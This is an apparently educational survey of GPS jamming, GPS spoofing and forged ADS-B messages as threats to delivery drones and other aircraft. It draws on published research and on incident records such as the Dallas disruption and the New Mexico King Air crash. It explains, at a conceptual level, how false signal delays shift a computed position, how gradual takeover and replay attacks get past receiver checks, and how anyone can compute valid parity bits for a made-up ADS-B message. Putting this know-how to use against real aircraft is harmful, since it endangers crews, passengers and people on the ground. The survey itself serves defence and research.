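# Spoofing, Jamming and Adversarial Attacks on Drone Navigation and Perception

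## How a drone finds its position and sees other aircraft

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, relies on satellite signals that give its position, radio broadcasts from other aircraft, and images from its own cameras. People can interfere with all three. Jamming covers a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a receiver or sensor a false signal that it processes as real. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model (software trained on examples, not written rule by rule) give a wrong output. These attacks matter most on flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody is watching the aircraft to notice if it goes off course.

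Amazon's MK30 delivery drone makes flights of this kind. Six propellers lift it straight up before it switches to flying on its wings. *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an article in the aviation magazine FLYING, lists a payload of up to 5 pounds, a top cruising speed of 73 mph and a range of about 7.5 miles from base. The drone flies no higher than 400 feet and drops the package from about 13 feet above the customer's yard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, approved it in October 2024, and Amazon reports that the approval allowed BVLOS flight from the first day at any new location.

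The MK30's flight software is proprietary, but two published designs, PX4 and ViSafe, show how software of this type works. PX4 is an open-source autopilot. ViSafe is an experimental collision avoidance system from Carnegie Mellon University that uses only cameras.

### Finding its own position

Each navigation satellite transmits the time and its own location. The receiver on the drone measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its clock is imperfect, and an error of one microsecond shifts every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver solves for the clock error along with its three coordinates:

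ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance to satellite i, sᵢ is that satellite's position, x is the drone's position, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. Four satellites give four equations, which are enough to solve for the three coordinates of x and the clock error b. GPS is the American system, and the general term for such systems is global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS.

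These equations do not depend on who sent the signal. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones have no other navigation source for following a route, staying inside a permitted area or returning home. The survey covers aircraft under 55 pounds. The MK30, which can weigh 82 pounds at take-off, has room for more sensors.

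Between satellite fixes, a drone updates its position estimate using an inertial measurement unit. Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration, which the software adds up over time to get speed and then distance. This calculation uses no radio signals, so jamming does not affect it, but the estimate drifts as sensor errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error a produces a position error of ½at² after time t, so an error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

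Cameras can slow that drift. Optical flow is the apparent motion of image texture between frames. If the drone is at height h and the ground below slides past at ω radians per second, after the software subtracts the aircraft's own rotation, its ground speed is roughly h·ω, so an error in height causes an error in speed. Visual odometry follows recognisable points through many frames and reconstructs the camera's path from the way they shift. Its errors also build up, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Either method can use conventional geometry or a learned model. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (Hashim, 2025) describes the combination of inertial unit and camera as a typical backup until a strong GPS signal returns.

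Sensor fusion combines a drone's sensor readings into the single estimate its autopilot needs. PX4 does this with an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing state from noisy measurements. The filter estimates the aircraft's orientation, velocity and position, as well as the wind, the local magnetic field and the current errors of the gyroscopes and accelerometers. It uses inertial data, at a minimum of 100 readings a second, only to predict the next state. It then corrects the prediction using satellite fixes, air pressure, compass readings, range finders and camera-based measurements. For each measurement, the filter computes the innovation, which is the gap between the predicted reading and the actual one, and moves the estimate by a fraction of it. The fraction is larger when the measurement is more certain relative to the prediction.

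PX4 checks satellite data before using it. By default, the data must meet minimum standards for ten seconds, including at least six satellites and a reported horizontal error below three metres. These checks are good at detecting a weak signal, but a high-quality false signal could pass them. The default settings are also based on the assumption that GNSS is generally reliable. If the filter has gone too long without accepting a satellite fix and has no other source of position, it resets to the satellite position.

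The control loops compare the estimated position with the planned route and adjust the motor speeds to change the drone's speed and tilt. They steer the estimated position onto the route, so the drone itself follows the route only if the estimate is right. If the estimate is 50 metres east of the true position, the autopilot will fly the drone 50 metres west of its route, and its own data will show no deviation.

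### Finding other aircraft

Cooperative aircraft make their positions known by radio, using devices grouped under the term electronic conspicuity. Many use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), an unencrypted message with the aircraft's identity, position and velocity. According to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025), the message is sent once a second, and the position comes from the sender's own GNSS receiver in conjunction with other sensors. An aircraft with bad satellite data can therefore broadcast a wrong position to the traffic around it. Other aircraft carry transponders, radios that reply when interrogated, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works out range, altitude and bearing from the replies.

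Drones mostly receive these ADS-B broadcasts rather than send them. According to Yu and colleagues, the FAA prohibited drones from transmitting ADS-B because it was worried about congestion on the frequency. Drones use Remote ID, a separate short-range broadcast that identifies them and gives their position to people nearby. For Amazon's MK30, an operations team keeps the drone in airspace that should be clear and monitors the position signals of other aircraft. Amazon says the drone's own ability to spot and avoid an aircraft may be "its last line of defense".

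A drone has to find non-cooperative aircraft by radar, camera or another sensor. Definitions of "non-cooperative" vary slightly. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice on its proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight, includes every aircraft that is not broadcasting its location by ADS-B or an approved alternative, so a transponder that only answers interrogations would not be enough. The proposal would require drones to detect these aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas. Amazon wants the requirement to cover more airspace and cites its own camera system as proof that drones can meet it. The final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

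Radar measures distance directly by timing an echo. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) consider it unsuitable for small drones because of its size, weight, power use and cost. A camera is light and cheap, but a single image gives only the direction of an aircraft, so software has to infer its distance.

### From detection to manoeuvre

Detect and avoid, the general term for finding other aircraft and keeping clear of them, has four steps. The table shows what kind of software performs each step in ViSafe and PX4.

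| Step | ViSafe, from camera images | PX4, from radio broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Learned models align frames, find aircraft, reject false alarms and estimate distance | A receiver decodes the position in the message |
| Track | A learned model predicts movement between frames; conventional filters follow the aircraft in space | Each new message supplies the latest position |
| Judge | Conventional formula using distance and closing speed | Conventional limits on distance and time to collision |
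| Manoeuvre | Conventional optimiser and autopilot | Conventional code holds, returns, lands or terminates the flight |

ViSafe checks for other aircraft eight times a second, each time starting from two consecutive greyscale frames. A neural network predicts the optical flow between them, mainly from the textured ground below the horizon, so the software can cancel the camera's own motion and make moving objects stand out. A second network marks the likely centres of aircraft and predicts each one's size, distance and previous location. A third then classifies a small crop around each candidate as an aircraft or rejects it.

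Conventional code then matches each detection with earlier ones and tracks each intruder (the other aircraft) with two Kalman filters, one for angles and one for range. Kapoor and colleagues separated them because the range, estimated by a network from a single camera, was much noisier than the angles and was degrading them. The code also computes the intruder's velocity by adding its velocity relative to the drone to the drone's own velocity. If the drone's estimate of its own motion is wrong, the intruder's computed velocity will be wrong too, even if every network works perfectly.

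To judge the danger, ViSafe computes

h = c + Dⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

where d is the distance to the intruder, ḋ is the rate at which it changes, D is the minimum separation, and c, n and k are tuned constants. A negative h means safe. When the aircraft are closing, ḋ is negative and pushes h up, so a fast approach triggers avoidance at a greater distance than a slow one. Fifty times a second, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the planned flight that keeps h within bounds, and the autopilot carries it out. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee of separation. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee holds only if the perception is always accurate, with no missed aircraft. An attack on the images would go around the proof without contradicting it.

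There is also little time to react. The team calculated that the cameras could reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 metres and a larger winged one at 525 metres. In the head-on tests, that left about 14 seconds before the aircraft met for the six-rotor drone and about 13 seconds for the winged one.

Even without an attacker, ViSafe performed much worse when the intruder was seen against the ground than against the sky. In simulated encounters, it came too close in 605 of 6,000 runs with the intruder above the horizon and in 5,466 of 6,000 with the intruder below it. In real flights of the same three kinds of encounter, it came too close in none of six above the horizon and four of six below. (The planned routes would have brought the aircraft too close every time.) Kapoor and colleagues describe the system as consistently maintaining separation, which fits the flights against the sky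 far better than those against the ground.

PX4's *ADS-B/FLARM/UTM Receivers* states that the software's traffic avoidance can assess only aircraft that broadcast their position. The software compares the reported position with the drone's own, without using images, and checks horizontal distance, vertical distance and estimated time to collision against set limits. According to PX4's *Detect and Avoid*, the default distances come from ASTM F3442, an industry standard. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and an aircraft is no longer "well clear" within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. Depending on the settings, a conflict produces a warning or makes the drone hold, return, land or terminate its flight. Because these checks use no learned model, an attacker could make a drone land or terminate its flight just by forging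 a message about an aircraft that does not exist.

Larger aircraft can use the newer ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. Engineers use simulation and optimisation to calculate in advance a score for each possible manoeuvre in each situation. In flight, the system looks up these scores in tables and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to manoeuvre. This is conventional software too, but the tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained neural networks that can replace them, in which case a learned model also evaluates the manoeuvres.

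An avoidance manoeuvre carries its own risk. In February 2025, during a test in Pendleton, Oregon, an Amazon employee deliberately flew a small drone above an MK30 hovering over a delivery spot. The MK30 detected the drone, descended to avoid it and struck a cart that the testers had placed below. The MK30 then landed, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and hit the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as failure to keep clear of an obstacle. A false detection could trigger the same kind of descent.

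### Attacks and ordinary faults on the same drone

If somebody jams the satellite frequencies while an MK30 delivery drone is halfway to a customer's yard, its receiver loses its fix and its position estimate begins to drift. The software can easily detect the loss and switch to a fallback. When jamming cuts the command link instead, drones commonly hover, return home or make a forced landing, as Sharifi and colleagues describe.

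If an attacker spoofed the satellite signals, the receiver would report a wrong position with no sign of a fault. The autopilot would then correct its course from that false position and carry the aircraft off its route. An adversarial example, such as a printed pattern in the yard, could cause the drone's vision model to classify an obstacle as clear ground even though the camera is working and the image is accurate.

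Those cases are hypothetical. Investigators have traced the MK30's real accidents to ordinary causes or have not yet given a cause. On October 1, 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the board's factual report, ground crews had scanned the area for obstructions at about 6:58 that morning, and the crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The next scan was not due until about midday. The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane reached 197 feet. The report does not explain why the onboard sensors failed to prevent either collision.

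Measuring altitude has been a recurring problem. Amazon paused its drone service in January 2025 after finding that desert dust could disturb an altitude sensor. The company called inaccurate readings extremely rare and said they had caused no safety event in service. Flight software receives the same wrong number whether dust, a programming error or an attacker produced it, and the cause may be hard to establish even afterwards. When two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed during testing in December 2024, Bloomberg reported that rain had interfered with their sensors, but the NTSB's final report, as FLYING notes, recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the board's finding that, in one of the crashes, a recent software update had produced an improper altitude indication and the drone lost engine power in flight.

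## GPS jamming and spoofing

A navigation satellite's signal travels more than 20,000 kilometres to reach a drone, and its power on arrival can be as low as −160 dBW (a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt), far below the background noise in the receiver. Civilian signals also follow a published format, so a receiver has difficulty distinguishing a real signal from a copy. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how attackers exploit these weaknesses and which defences a drone can carry. Researchers have known since at least the early 1990s that satellite navigation is insecure, according to Felux, Lenders and colleagues.

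### Why the signal is easy to overpower

A receiver can pick out such a faint signal only because the signal's pattern is known in advance. Each satellite repeats its own code, a fixed pattern of pulses. The receiver generates a copy of the code, slides it along in time and compares it with the incoming signal. When the two line up, thousands of pulses add together while the noise mostly cancels out, producing a sharp spike called a correlation peak. The receiver uses the timing of this peak to determine when the signal arrived.

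The received power of a radio signal falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter one kilometre from the drone needs only about one 400-millionth of the power of a satellite 20,000 kilometres away for its signal to arrive equally strong. A jammer uses this advantage to raise the noise until the correlation peak disappears, while a spoofer uses it to create a second peak, which the receiver then follows.

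Strong jamming can also overload the circuits that amplify and digitise the signal. The receiver adjusts its amplification automatically, but only within a limited range. Beyond that range it clips the waveform, and software cannot restore the lost information.

### How a false delay becomes a false position

Engineers call the distance that a receiver measures a pseudorange, because it includes errors as well as distance. The equation from the previous section, with a term for the smaller errors, is

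ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b + eᵢ

where eᵢ covers effects such as the atmosphere slowing the signal. The receiver corrects for eᵢ as well as it can, which leaves four unknowns: the three coordinates of the drone's position x and the clock error b.

A spoofer that makes a signal seem to arrive later by a time τᵢ adds c·τᵢ to the pseudorange. One microsecond of false delay therefore makes a satellite appear 300 metres further away. If the spoofer delays every satellite by the same τ, however, the equation becomes

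ρᵢ + c·τ = |x − sᵢ| + c·(b + τ) + eᵢ

and the receiver finds the same position x as before. Only its clock error has changed.

A simplified case shows how unequal delays move the position. Suppose that a drone can move only along an east–west line, with one satellite far off at each end. It has two unknowns, its position and its clock error, and two measurements. If false delays add W metres to the western pseudorange and E metres to the eastern one, the errors in the solution are

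position error (eastward) = (W − E)/2

clock error (in metres) = (W + E)/2

Delaying the signals from both satellites by one microsecond adds 300 metres to each measured distance (W = E = 300), so the computed position doesn't change but the clock is off by one microsecond. Delaying only the western satellite's signal by one microsecond moves the computed position 150 metres east and puts the clock off by half a microsecond.

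With exactly four satellites, a receiver working in three dimensions can almost always find a position and clock error that fit the pseudoranges perfectly, even if some of them are false. With a fifth satellite, a single false pseudorange will usually be inconsistent with the others, and the receiver can try to identify it. This check fails when a spoofer forges all the pseudoranges to match the same false location, because they are then consistent. Zeng and colleagues describe spoofers that do this across several satellite constellations at once.

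The equal-delay result also explains an accidental form of spoofing. A repeater collects satellite signals at one antenna and sends them out from another, adding the same delay to all of them. A receiver that locks onto the output therefore computes the position of the repeater's collecting antenna and sets its clock late. An FAA guide lists signals escaping from avionics repair shops at airports among the causes of unintentional interference, according to a March report by NBAA (2026), an American business aviation association. Clock errors matter too, because avionics and communication networks use GNSS as a common time reference, as ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, points out.

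The same arithmetic makes a drone hard to steer by spoofing. When a single transmitter sends a full set of false satellite signals, the drone's own movement changes all their delays equally. This changes the receiver's computed clock error but not its computed position, however far the drone flies. Suppose the false signals place a hovering drone ten metres east of its hover point. The autopilot flies west to correct the error, but the computed position does not change, so the drone keeps flying west. To control the drone, the spoofer has to keep changing the false position in a way that is consistent with the autopilot's commands.

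### What the receiver registers and what the drone does

The table compares typical cases. A drone's actual response depends on its other sensors and on its fail-safe, the action its software takes when it detects a fault.

| Attack | What the receiver registers | What the drone may do |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Signal quality collapses, satellites drop out and the position disappears | Hover and drift, land, or try to return using other sensors |
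| Abrupt spoofing | Loss of signal for tens of seconds, then a strong signal at a different position | Hover during the gap, then navigate from the false position |
| Gradual takeover | A strong, uninterrupted signal whose position slides away from the truth | Continue the mission while flying off its route |

Jamming often degrades a receiver's output before cutting it off completely. In one experiment cited by Zeng and colleagues, a commercial receiver produced a valid position only 16% of the time when the jamming was about three million times stronger than the satellite signal, and 14% of the time when it was ten million times stronger. Intermittent fixes can be awkward for flight software, which must repeatedly check whether the signal is good enough to use.

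A hovering drone without a satellite fix can keep itself level using gyroscopes and hold its height using air pressure. Neither measures its speed over the ground, so the drone will drift with the wind unless a camera or another sensor provides that information. In a wind of 5 metres per second, it could drift up to 300 metres in a minute.

Some drones can lose precision even when jamming does not reach them. Surveying and agricultural drones often use real-time kinematic positioning, in which a receiver at a known point on the ground sends them corrections that improve accuracy to a few centimetres. Jamming the ground receiver can stop these corrections.

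Abrupt spoofing starts much like jamming. The strong false signal breaks the receiver's lock on the satellites, so the receiver searches again and finds the false signal first. In a gradual takeover, the spoofer aligns the false signal with the real one and raises its power until the receiver follows it. The spoofer then shifts the false signal away from the real one, so the receiver never loses its lock.

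A false position can cause a drone's safety features to misdirect it or make it land. A drone returning home flies towards stored coordinates and lands when its receiver indicates that it has reached them, so a false position could make it land somewhere else. If the drone was receiving a false signal when it stored its take-off point, the stored coordinates would be wrong, and it could fly to them even after the real signal returned. Geofencing, which uses position to keep drones out of restricted areas, has a similar weakness. In a 2015 demonstration by Huang and Yang, a false position inside a no-fly zone made a DJI drone land.

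In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) studied how drones' fail-safes affect spoofing attacks. They asked whether security forces could use spoofing to lead a hostile drone away from a protected site, since jamming might leave a drone carrying explosives hovering above the site. With government approval, they tested four consumer drones in field experiments and software simulations.

The DJI Phantom 3 Standard and Phantom 4 hovered without GPS when they lost the signal. When they received a signal again, they went back to hovering with GPS, even if the new signal was false. The Parrot Bebop 2 also hovered when it lost the signal, but it resumed its planned route once it had one again. Ten times a second, the 3DR Solo compared the velocity reported by GPS with the velocity predicted from its motion sensors. After more than ten errors, it stopped using GPS and did not automatically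 go back to it.

The Solo's fail-safe was the hardest of these to exploit once it had triggered, because spoofing no longer had any effect. Noh and colleagues avoided triggering it by keeping the false data close to the prediction. They moved all four drones in chosen directions, with errors of less than 20 degrees for the Phantom 3, 3 for the Phantom 4, 10 for the Bebop 2 and 9 for the Solo.

These models are old, and we can't tell from their results how a current delivery drone would respond, but the design problem they expose remains. Earlier researchers had suggested treating a lost signal as a sign of attack. But drones regularly lose GPS among tall buildings, so manufacturers designed some of them to wait for a signal and carry on. Automatic recovery makes a drone more useful in a city but also easier to spoof. PX4's default reset to the satellite position after a long gap is a similar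 compromise.

### Experiments on taking over a drone

Diverting a drone with false GPS signals is easier than controlling its flight with them. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) investigates what it would take to control all of a drone's movements using false GPS signals alone, without crashing it.

The team built a signal generator that could produce any trajectory and change it immediately with a keyboard or joystick. Earlier approaches that play back a fixed path cannot adjust if the drone does something unexpected. They tested the generator over the air on commercial drones from DJI and Autel inside a controlled chamber, which kept the false signals away from other receivers. They tried some strategies meant to work on any drone and others designed for a particular model, aiming to control both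 speed and direction.

The commercial drones were still vulnerable to GPS spoofing, but complete control required adjusting the signals carefully in real time. An attacker does not need complete control to cause an accident, because a crude attack might be enough to push a drone into a building. Stealing a drone or delivering it to a chosen place is much harder. Testing in a chamber also leaves out much of what complicates an attack outdoors, including wind, long distances, and competing satellite signals that change as the drone moves. The study is strong evidence that the drones' software could be misled, but weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed in the field.

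More recent work has focused on attacks that adapt to the target and avoid detection. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues used a simulation platform to track two drones' positions and adjust the false GPS signals accordingly. The drones miscalculated their positions and collided at a predetermined point.

Chang and colleagues looked for moments when a target depends most on satellites, such as when a vehicle leaves a tunnel and corrects the error it built up inside. Attacking at those moments raised the success rate from under 40% to about 75%. The tunnel example comes from road navigation, but a drone coming out from behind a building may also need a satellite fix to correct its drift.

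Covert attacks are designed to make changes small enough for the navigation filter to accept. Gao and colleagues produced a heading error of 1.13 degrees within 670 seconds without triggering an alarm. A drone that flew another 10 kilometres with that error would end up about 200 metres to one side of its route. In tests on a road vehicle that combined satellite and inertial navigation, Geng and colleagues achieved a position error of 157 metres within 100 seconds, an average drift of about 1.6 metres per second, or walking pace.

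Drones flying in a group may be able to detect spoofing by comparing their positions, because receivers that all get false signals from a single transmitter compute nearly the same position even when they are metres apart. Ceccato and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this clue by using several transmitters to shift the whole formation while preserving its spacing. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack that also preserves the distance between receivers, using synchronised transmitters spread over a wide area. Fitting two GPS receivers to one drone and checking the distance between their computed positions is therefore useful against simple spoofers, but not against the GNSS-WASP attack.

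Zeng and colleagues consider these adaptive and covert methods the most serious current threats. The results they collect show that the methods can work, although several come from simulations or road vehicles, and some assume the attacker knows the target's navigation filter in detail. The results do not include a success rate for attacks on modern commercial drones in ordinary flight.

### Defences in the receiver

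A drone cannot easily do without satellite navigation. Zeng and colleagues call it the only practical way to get a precise absolute position over long periods, since inertial and camera-based estimates work only over shorter ones. The receiver is therefore an obvious place to put defences.

Most modern receivers include some form of interference monitoring. They can measure the signal-to-noise ratio, the automatic gain setting, and how energy is spread across time and frequency. Jamming disturbs all of these, so a receiver can usually detect the interference. It may not be able to determine whether the interference is deliberate, and detecting it does not restore the position.

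Spoofing leaves subtler signs than jamming. While the real and false correlation peaks overlap, their combined shape is distorted. Reflections from buildings cause similar distortions, so a sensitive detector will raise false alarms in cities. Once the false peak has moved clear of the real one, it may look normal, so the best opportunity to detect the takeover can be brief.

A drone that is warned of an attack in time still lacks a usable position. Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues tried to solve this in *SemperFi* with a receiver that keeps tracking the genuine satellites during an attack. It combines the GPS fail-safe in the drone's navigation filter with a module that retrieves the genuine signal. It needs only one antenna, which makes it more practical for a small drone than designs that need several. The receiver must still be able to recover the genuine signal, which strong enough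 jamming can make impossible.

A receiver that uses more constellations can compare more satellites, and one that uses more frequencies is harder to block completely. ICAO notes that current approvals in civil aviation still use a single frequency band, which makes deliberate jamming easier. Buono, a director at the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), says receivers that use two frequencies and several constellations are among the improvements now arriving.

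A receiver that uses several satellite constellations can still be vulnerable to a single attack. GPS and the European system Galileo both broadcast civilian signals around 1575.42 MHz, so noise there affects both. Broadband jamming can cover several bands at once. A spoofer can also forge signals from more than one constellation, but it must keep all the false measurements consistent.

An antenna array helps by measuring the direction signals come from, which the pseudorange equation does not include. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while signals from a single spoofer all arrive from one place. A receiver with several antennas can detect this by comparing the tiny differences in arrival time between them. It can also combine the antennas' outputs so that signals from the attacker's direction cancel out. An array of N antennas can generally cancel at most N − 1 separate sources,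 so an attacker can get past it by using more transmitters than that.

The American military's Gray Eagle drone carries an anti-jamming antenna array. Smaller drones have less room for the antennas, less power for the processing and less money for either. A metal enclosure around the underside of an ordinary antenna is a simpler option. It blocks signals from near the horizon, where a ground-based jammer is likely to be, but it may also block signals from satellites low in the sky, and it becomes less reliable when the drone tilts.

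Authentication addresses the lack of proof that a signal came from a satellite. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a short cryptographic tag to the satellite's navigation data. The satellite computes the tag with a secret key and broadcasts the key a little later. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, recomputes the tag and compares it with the one it received. An attacker who forges navigation data before the satellite broadcasts the key cannot compute a matching tag.

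Authenticating navigation messages makes it much harder to alter their data, such as the satellite's stated position. It does not protect against jamming, which prevents the receiver from getting the messages at all. It also does not prove when a signal should have arrived, and the receiver calculates its position from arrival times. An attacker can therefore replay a genuine message late, which leaves its authentication tag valid but makes the pseudorange wrong.

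In the simplest replay, the signals from all the satellites have the same extra delay, and the receiver reports the place where the attacker recorded them. Earlier attacks on authenticated signals required someone to record them at the location the attacker wanted the victim to report. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) showed in *Cryptography Is Not Enough* that an attacker could make a receiver report an arbitrary location in real time without breaking any cryptography.

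Encrypted military signals can sometimes be replayed. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that estimate the hidden code as it arrives and retransmit it. An accurate independent clock would help a receiver spot the added delay, but small drones generally have cheap quartz clocks. An uncorrected clock that runs fast by one part in a million gains a microsecond every second. The other main way to detect replay is to compare GPS with sensors that do not use radio.

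### How often aircraft encounter interference

Recorded incidents mostly involve crewed aircraft, whose pilots can report them. In the first half of 2024, civil aviation in the Baltic region reported more than 1,600 cases of GNSS interference, which Zeng and colleagues link to electronic warfare. The UK has fewer problems, but a CAA safety notice warns drone operators as well as pilots that interference has increased since 2022 and has also occurred in the UK.

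In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on attacks against aircraft communications. In its summary, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, GAO warns that the FAA has no continuous monitoring to detect interference as it happens, so it can investigate only after someone reports a problem. Suitable tools exist, but FAA officials cited budget constraints. GAO made nine recommendations and thinks the FAA should start by fully assessing the threats and what it needs to address them.

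That gap particularly affects drones. A pilot who loses GPS can tell air traffic control, which can warn others. A small drone may land or drift away without the FAA receiving a report, and its operator may blame a faulty receiver. Official counts probably miss many such cases.

GAO's main American example of spoofing is a 2022 disruption around Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures and forced pilots to use ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO calls it a spoofing attack but does not identify a transmitter or an attacker in its summary.

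ASSURE's *Mitigating GPS and ADS-B Risks for UAS* (2023), a study by four universities for the FAA, analysed the Dallas event using the navigation integrity category (NIC). Aircraft include the NIC in their ADS-B broadcasts to indicate the limit they can place on their own position error. A NIC of 7 corresponds to a radius of about 370 metres, and lower numbers mean a larger possible error. The study mapped where the NIC fell below 7 and broke the event down by altitude, heading and area.

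Such data can show where aircraft had trouble, but not who caused it or why. A drop in NIC also does not show whether the problem was jamming or spoofing. Jamming can lower NIC by degrading the signal, while a convincing false signal might leave NIC high, so GAO's label needs separate evidence.

GAO describes both the Dallas disruption and one at Denver the same year as attacks, while The Space Review uses the more neutral term "interference". The FAA guide reported by NBAA gives Denver as an example of unintentional interference and attributes it to an unauthorised transmitter. Investigators appear to have published no comparable explanation for Dallas, so its cause is best treated as unknown.

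Much of the known jamming in Britain is official. CAA's *Upcoming Jamming Activity Jul/Aug 2026* (2026) warned of a "significant number" of jamming events in July and August. It said most such events affect GNSS and the licence-exempt frequencies used by drones and by devices that help pilots see nearby traffic. For detailed guidance, the alert refers operators to a 2023 circular, which sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) summarises.

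According to that guidance, the growth in jamming comes largely from military and police efforts to stop drones. Large military trials have affected GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles away and as high as 40,000 feet. Police and other agencies also use lower-power jammers to protect public events, sometimes at short notice in an emergency. A drone with permission to fly nearby can lose its satellite position, control link and video feed at the same time. The jamming may also disable return-to-home and geofencing, which the operator would be relying on in that situation.

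The CAA requires organisers of planned jamming to coordinate with airspace users, and it usually announces events a few days ahead. Maps divide the affected area into green zones, where interference is unlikely, amber zones, where it is possible, and red zones, where it is probable. The announcements and maps help operators decide whether to fly, but they cannot cover an unplanned police response or an illegal jammer.

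The most serious recent American case involved a crewed aircraft. On May 14, 2026, a Beechcraft King Air C90 air ambulance struck a mountain ridge in New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The plane was flying from Roswell to collect a patient in Ruidoso when it crashed at 12:15 a.m., according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The military was jamming GPS in the region at the time.

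*GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, an account by AOPA, an American pilots' association, follows the investigators' timeline. Shortly after midnight, the crew told air traffic control that they had lost GPS and asked for a heading. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. The controller asked for the jamming to stop, and the King Air's ADS-B reports returned to their normal rate at about 12:07. A minute later, the crew reported seeing Ruidoso and asked to continue visually. The controller cleared them, and at 12:10 air traffic control told the military that jamming could resume. The King Air's ADS-B reports became sparse again at about the same time. Five minutes later, the aircraft hit the ridge at 9,950 feet, on a clear but moonless night.

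*Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the GPS malfunction to the jamming. That finding does not explain why the aircraft hit a mountain. The pilots' briefing included a notice about GPS interference, but it gave the area as coordinates without a map.

The military may have been jamming GPS to protect civilian aircraft from spoofing. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) cites Todd Humphreys, a researcher who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range. He explained that some tests there involve spoofing, and that the Army placed jammers around the perimeter to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft. He was describing the range's general practice, so his account does not establish which tests were under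 way that night.

The NTSB's preliminary report on the crash, as covered in AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* (2026), gives no probable cause and does not identify jamming or anything else as a contributing factor. The laboratory went further, writing that the NTSB had considered jamming a factor, and so did AOPA, which described the crash as apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor.

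## False ADS-B and electronic conspicuity messages

A drone flying out of its pilot's sight detects most nearby aircraft by receiving their radio broadcasts. Someone with a suitable transmitter can imitate these broadcasts. Most of the messages include nothing that would let a receiver confirm who sent them, and none contains proof that the reported position is true.

### What the messages contain

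An ADS-B message is 112 bits long, including a 24-bit address that identifies the aircraft, 56 bits of data and 24 parity bits. Aircraft send their position, velocity and callsign in separate messages, which the receiver combines into one track using the address. Jansen, Niu and colleagues note in *Trust the Crowd* (2021) that aircraft have needed ADS-B to enter most of the world's airspace since January 2020, and that a receiver can pick up the messages from up to 700 kilometres away.

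The parity bits come from a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a polynomial M(x) whose coefficients are the ones and zeros. It multiplies M(x) by x²⁴ to make room for the parity bits, divides by a fixed polynomial G(x) and appends the remainder R(x):

T(x) = x²⁴·M(x) + R(x)

In binary arithmetic, adding the remainder makes T(x) divisible by G(x). If noise flips some bits, the receiver gets T(x) + E(x), where E(x) marks the flipped bits. Dividing this by G(x) leaves a remainder unless E(x) is also divisible by G(x). The check catches any burst of errors up to 24 bits long and misses about one in 17 million random corruptions.

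Because G(x) is public and the calculation uses no secret, anyone can compute the correct parity bits for a made-up message, just as anyone can work out the check digit for an invented card number. A message that passes the check has almost certainly arrived unchanged, but the check does not verify who sent it.

Europe accepts several forms of electronic conspicuity. FLARM's *EASA introduces ADS-L in new U-Space regulation, further defines e-Conspicuity* (2022) lists certified ADS-B on either of two frequencies, mobile phone networks, and a newer low-power broadcast called ADS-L (the L stands for "Light"). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts the air-to-air range of ADS-L at more than 10 kilometres in *Technical Aspects and Interoperability* (2025).

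EASA's *Technical Specification for ADS-L transmissions using SRD-860 frequency band* (2025) specifies message fields that include position, altitude, speed, direction, aircraft category, emergency status and estimated accuracy. A device in flight should send them at least once a second. ADS-L uses the same parity check as ADS-B. It also scrambles the data by default, but the key is published and all zeros, so the scrambling helps detect errors but doesn't keep the data secret.

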